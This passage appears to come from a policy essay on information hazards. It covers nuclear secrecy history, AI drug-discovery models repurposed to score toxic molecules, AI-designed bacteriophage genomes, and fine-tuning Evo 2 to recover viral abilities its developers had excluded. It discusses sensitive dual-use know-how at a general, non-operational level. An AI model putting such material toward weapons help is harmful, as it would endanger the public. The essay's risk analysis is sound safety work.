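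Censorship became nearly complete only in the summer of 1940. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards what is now called plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. The physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded journal editors to send uranium papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited group. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that their authors would get credit.

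This arrangement allowed the government to release information later. In 1946, the US Army wanted to make useful wartime research generally available where this wouldn't endanger national security (APS News, 2024). But a government can't take back information once it is public. After US energy secretary Hazel O'Leary released nuclear information in the 1990s, her successors went back to keeping more secrets but couldn't reverse her disclosures (Secrecy News, 2021).

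### What the Smyth Report released

The US government did something close to publishing a theory while keeping the engineering secret. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's technical history of the bomb project. According to the Nuclear Museum, the history covered the main laboratories and production sites and the basic physical processes behind the weapons.

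The historian Alex Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, gives two reasons for the report's release. The scientists who proposed it thought citizens needed some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to tell the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on it that they could now discuss anything in the report but had to treat everything else as secret. He feared that without a clear boundary, many small leaks would end secrecy. Smyth later remarked, in an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, that the idea had support both from people who wanted to release as much as possible and from those who wanted to release as little as possible.

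The rules for what the Smyth Report could include amounted to an estimate of how hard each fact would be for others to work out. Smyth could include facts that competent scientists already knew or could guess, and facts with "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". He could also include a finding if fifteen scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could have made it within a year. Basic nuclear physics met these rules, but according to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), the design work, metallurgy and chemistry done at Los Alamos did not. Smyth's draft chapters on the laboratory left out so much of its work that its director, Robert Oppenheimer, disliked them.

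The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose dissertation Wellerstein discusses, found two reasons for the emphasis on physics. Officials considered basic physics less likely to reveal critical secrets than chemistry or engineering, and Smyth had a physicist's idea of what counted as interesting science. Wellerstein thinks readers of her work have underrated the second reason. In August 1944 only about a fifth of the staff at Los Alamos belonged to its theoretical and experimental physics divisions. A laboratory that draws the line between theory and engineering today could make a similar mistake if it assumes that the work its leading scientists most admire is also the most important.

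Some officials argued that the release would help the Soviet Union too much, and the British agreed to it only under pressure. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes that the report was accurate and that countries seeking weapons found it useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves.

### Filling in the gaps

The first people known to have tried to figure out how atomic weapons work from public sources were nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, four of them graduate students. In autumn 1945 they held seminars on atomic weapons and reactors, using the Smyth Report and the open literature. None had worked on the bomb or was an expert on the topics. They wanted to show that scientific secrecy was futile, and had no interest in building a bomb. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes what happened when they tried to publish.

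One chapter outlined an approach to bomb design that the Smyth Report had left out and the government kept classified until 1951. An official accused the group of seeing secret reports. The physicists replied that a suspicious production figure came from a remark by Bohr in the *New York Times*, and that a technical term that had also raised suspicion was in the dictionary. A naval officer who had worked on the bomb still suspected that they had picked up hints from acquaintances at Los Alamos. If he was right, the seminars are weaker evidence of what people can derive from published sources alone.

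Reviewers at Los Alamos noticed that they couldn't ask the authors to delete particular sentences without revealing which ones were correct. They recommended saying nothing. Groves insisted on removing the section, and the authors agreed. By then they had sent out 30 or 40 copies of the draft, and the publisher had apparently lost the list of recipients. The book came out in late 1948 without the section, and hardly anyone noticed it.

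Capable readers had thus worked out a withheld idea within months, which is evidence against the hope that a laboratory can publish a theory safely by cutting out its most dangerous part. But they had only worked out the idea, not produced a working weapon. Censoring it also did little to delay the Soviet Union, since Klaus Fuchs had already passed on a far more detailed description.

### The *Progressive* case

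In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, wrote an article for the American magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. Wilson (2021) says in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* that Morland put it together from interviews with weapons scientists and from encyclopedia articles. The US government asked a court to stop publication.

Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, temporarily banned publication of the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country work faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also required a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. The magazine argued that the information was already public, but the physicist Hans Bethe testified that the public literature did not contain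 the article's main design concepts, and Warren agreed that some were new. Warren also gave some weight to Morland's skill, because Morland had needed expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly banning the article would infringe the freedom of the press, but that error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. This reasoning is persuasive when publication could have such a result, but it would justify banning almost anything with even a slight connection to a catastrophe. A judge or a laboratory also has to estimate how much difference publishing the text would make.

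Warren pointed out that only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American test, and he took this as evidence that the information mattered. But he also accepted that industry was the main barrier, which could explain the same fact, so it doesn't show how much secrecy contributed.

The government gave up on the ban after other publications printed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November 1979. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Twenty Years After* (1999) describes it as a broad conceptual account with some errors.

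The bulletin also reports a similar argument from 1999, over a drawing of an American warhead in a congressional report. Sam Cohen, a former weapons designer, said that any competent nuclear scientist could work back from the drawing to the design. Allen Thomson, a former CIA scientist, replied that it left out crucial features. Like the two sides in 1979, they disagreed about how much work it would take to derive a design from what had been published. Cohen also hadn't known that a news magazine had printed the drawing four years earlier. Someone who has spent a career with secrets may be a good judge of what is dangerous without knowing what is already public, so a laboratory's reviewers need to include people who know the open literature.

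### Materials and motives

Producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Manhattan Project spending supports this. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the main uranium and plutonium sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford cost about $1.58 billion by the end of 1945, about 21 times the $74 million cost of Los Alamos, which designed the bombs.

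In an interview with Susan D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein said that whether a country had access to written information usually doesn't explain why it succeeded or failed in getting nuclear weapons. He attributed the failures to politics, cost, treaties, allies, enemies and saboteurs. He thought the best case for secrecy was that it may slow a country down and give diplomats more time. He didn't consider that argument crazy, but said it was hard to find evidence for it.

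But control of materials doesn't explain everything either, because a country that can't buy fissile material can try to make it. The gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium, has made this easier. R. Scott Kemp of MIT found that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with few technical and human resources. He also concluded that existing controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes, MIT News reports. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp suggests that governments may have to pay more attention to why countries want weapons.

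For small groups, the need for fissile material has probably been a much stronger barrier than secrecy about theory. The Nth Country Experiment also suggests this, since its physicists never had to obtain the material. Both barriers are weaker for countries with some industry, and much depends on whether their governments want a bomb.

In nuclear physics, a model's answers are therefore more hazardous than another general theory. Libraries already hold the physics, so publishing more of it would add little. A government with industry and material needs help with specific faults in its plant, and a capable model could give that help one question at a time unless its owner refused. A theory that showed how to make fissile material cheaply with ordinary equipment would reverse this conclusion, because it would permanently remove the main barrier for every reader, even if model owners later refused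 to help.

### Forty thousand molecules

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early demonstration in chemistry of how an opaque model could help someone seeking to cause harm. A small American drug company used one program to propose molecules and another to predict their toxicity, so that it could avoid poisons. For a conference on threats to arms control, the researchers made the system favor toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as sufficiently toxic, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

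The researchers made none of the molecules and did not study how to make them, so nobody knows how many of the new ones are as toxic as predicted or can be made at all. A chemist who could make and test one candidate a week would need about 770 years to finish the list. The toxicity predictor was trained on measurements and contained no readable explanation of why a molecule is poisonous.

A written theory of toxicity would be most useful at that point. It would describe which process in the body a molecule disrupts and which changes would strengthen or weaken the effect. A reader could use it to discard most of the false leads. If it cut the list to 40 candidates, the same chemist could test them all in under a year. The theory would also help a reader adapt after a failure, as the lake theory does.

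But a malicious person has little need for new poisons, because the known ones are deadly enough. The obstacles are obtaining controlled ingredients, making the substance without being killed by it, and spreading it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, a purpose-built plant and ample money, yet its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than its members had hoped. A theory of how poisons act in the body would have removed none of these obstacles.

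The same theory has clear uses in defence. Doctors have known for decades how nerve agents disrupt signals between nerves and muscles, and they use that knowledge to treat farm workers poisoned by pesticides that act similarly. With a fuller theory, they might be able to treat poisoning by a molecule they had never seen, as long as they recognised its effects. A list of 40,000 structures doesn't give doctors this ability, though inspectors could use it to look for gaps in their controls.

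The opaque system adds to the hazard mainly by proposing new molecules that existing controls may miss. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, but customs officers and suppliers rely largely on lists of named chemicals and chemical families, which may not include a new molecule. Urbina and colleagues suggested that companies put such models behind an interface with a waiting list, so that people could query them only after checks on who they are. They conceded that others could build a similar system from public data and open software, so restrictions at one company would have limited effect.

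Governments have begun to respond. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, held a conference on AI in Morocco in 2024, and its scientific advisers set up a working group on the subject the following year. *Autonomous Chemical Research with Large Language Models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes a language-model system that planned ordinary chemical reactions and carried them out with automated laboratory instruments. The system needed a well-equipped laboratory and people to run it, but it did some of the work that previously required a trained chemist.

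In chemistry too, unrestricted answers from an opaque model are more hazardous than an explicit theory, especially when the model gives practical help with making a substance as well as proposing one. A general theory of toxicity helps doctors and drug companies a great deal but does not make the hardest steps of an attack easier. This conclusion would change if a theory explained how to make dangerous substances easily from ingredients that nobody could control. Cheap automated laboratories would make the conclusion more urgent rather than reverse it, because their users could have thousands of opaque proposals tested without understanding any of them.

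### A theory of a trait and a model that writes sequences

Plant breeders who want wheat to survive drought could use either a causal theory or an opaque model. The theory might explain that a certain gene makes leaf pores close earlier, which saves water but slows growth because less carbon dioxide gets in. The model might output twenty altered versions of the gene, each with a predicted score. The breeders could plant wheat carrying each version without knowing why any of them should work.

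The theory is worth less when trials are cheap, because breeders can run more of them. If 5% of the model's proposals work, breeders who can afford only ten trials have a 40% chance of at least one success. If the theory helps them choose proposals so that half their attempts work, ten trials make success almost certain. But breeders who can afford 100 trials have a 99% chance without the theory.

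The same applies to harmful uses, and so far testing has not been cheap. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2025), in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, concluded that AI tools could design fairly simple biological structures, such as individual toxins, but not a virus from scratch. The tools could suggest changes to existing pathogens only to a limited extent, partly because nobody had collected suitable training data. Somebody would still have to make whatever a tool proposed and test it in a laboratory.

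Part of that assessment soon became outdated. In September 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked. The team had started from a small, thoroughly studied virus and trained the models further on its relatives, so the result doesn't show that models can design viruses that infect people. But the team could identify the 16 working designs through laboratory tests, without having to explain why they worked and the others failed.

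### Leaving data out

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by choosing its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025 by the Arc Institute and its partners, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. As they intended, the model did poorly on these viruses, but the exclusion also made it less useful to researchers working on treatments for them.

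Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it on the kind of data its developers left out. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, trained it further on viral data and recovered some of the missing ability. Excluding data therefore protects much better when the owner keeps the model's weights private.

A laboratory releasing a biological theory can leave out an entry about a particular virus, but much of what makes a virus dangerous follows from general facts about how cells take in proteins, copy genes and detect infection. Those facts also explain cancer, allergies and how ordinary drugs work, so removing them would leave very little of the theory.

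### Who gets to see it

Several proposals would let some people use dangerous biological knowledge without releasing it to everyone. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) suggests sorting data on pathogens into levels, like the safety levels used for laboratories. Most data would stay open, and the strictest controls would cover the small part that could teach a model how changes in a virus's genes affect dangerous traits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, has proposed managed access to the AI tools themselves, with stricter checks on users of tools that could do more harm.

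These arrangements suit data and models better than theories. Approved researchers can analyse a large dataset on a secure computer without taking a copy, and the owner can see what they did. But someone who has read a two-page theory can remember it. If 500 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of a leak within ten years is over 99%, compared with 18% if only 20 people have access. A laboratory could therefore share a dangerous theory with a few vaccine developers for a limited time, but it should expect a theory shared with a whole profession to become public.

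### Slow countermeasures

A vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software fix. Researchers designed one of the first COVID-19 vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. They then had to test, manufacture and distribute it, and regulators in Britain and the United States did not authorise any COVID-19 vaccine until December.

Those months matter because a contagious virus keeps spreading. If cases doubled every two weeks, one case would become 128 in 14 weeks and nearly 17 million in 48. A real outbreak would slow as people became immune or avoided one another, but there would still be vastly more cases after the longer delay. Contagion also means that one successful attacker could do vast harm, whereas a chemical attack ends when the substance runs out.

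The vaccine design took only days partly because of theory. Scientists had spent years studying how the proteins that viruses use to enter cells change shape. They had worked out how to hold such a protein in the shape the immune system most needs to recognise, and had already tried this on related viruses. Opaque models can propose vaccines too, and clinical trials can test these without anyone knowing why they work. But a theory may apply to a whole family of viruses, so developers can use it to prepare before an outbreak.

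That advantage depends on who gets the theory first and what they do with it. If a theory of how a virus becomes more contagious were published, attackers and vaccine developers would start at the same time, but the developers would have much more work to do. If the laboratory instead gave the theory to a few developers two years earlier, they might have a vaccine ready for trials by the time the theory became public. Health authorities might need early access too, as the argument over H5N1 showed.

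Publishing theories is safe and very useful in most of biology. The exception is a theory of what makes pathogens spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. Publishing such a theory is more hazardous than letting people query an opaque model, provided the model's owner checks users and refuses dangerous questions. This is because the theory applies to many pathogens, nobody can recall it, and defences take months or years to develop. An unrestricted model that could both suggest how to alter a pathogen in these ways and guide a beginner through the work would be more hazardous than the theory, since most people who might misuse the theory could do little with it alone.

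Cheap automated laboratories could also reverse this conclusion. Today a theory saves a malicious reader from making and testing hundreds of designs that fail, which few people could do. If anyone could order those tests from a machine that did not screen requests, an opaque model's proposals would be nearly as useful as a theory, and far more people could use them. Faster defences would make the theory less dangerous. If developers could produce and distribute a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus within a few weeks, they might gain more from a published theory than attackers would.
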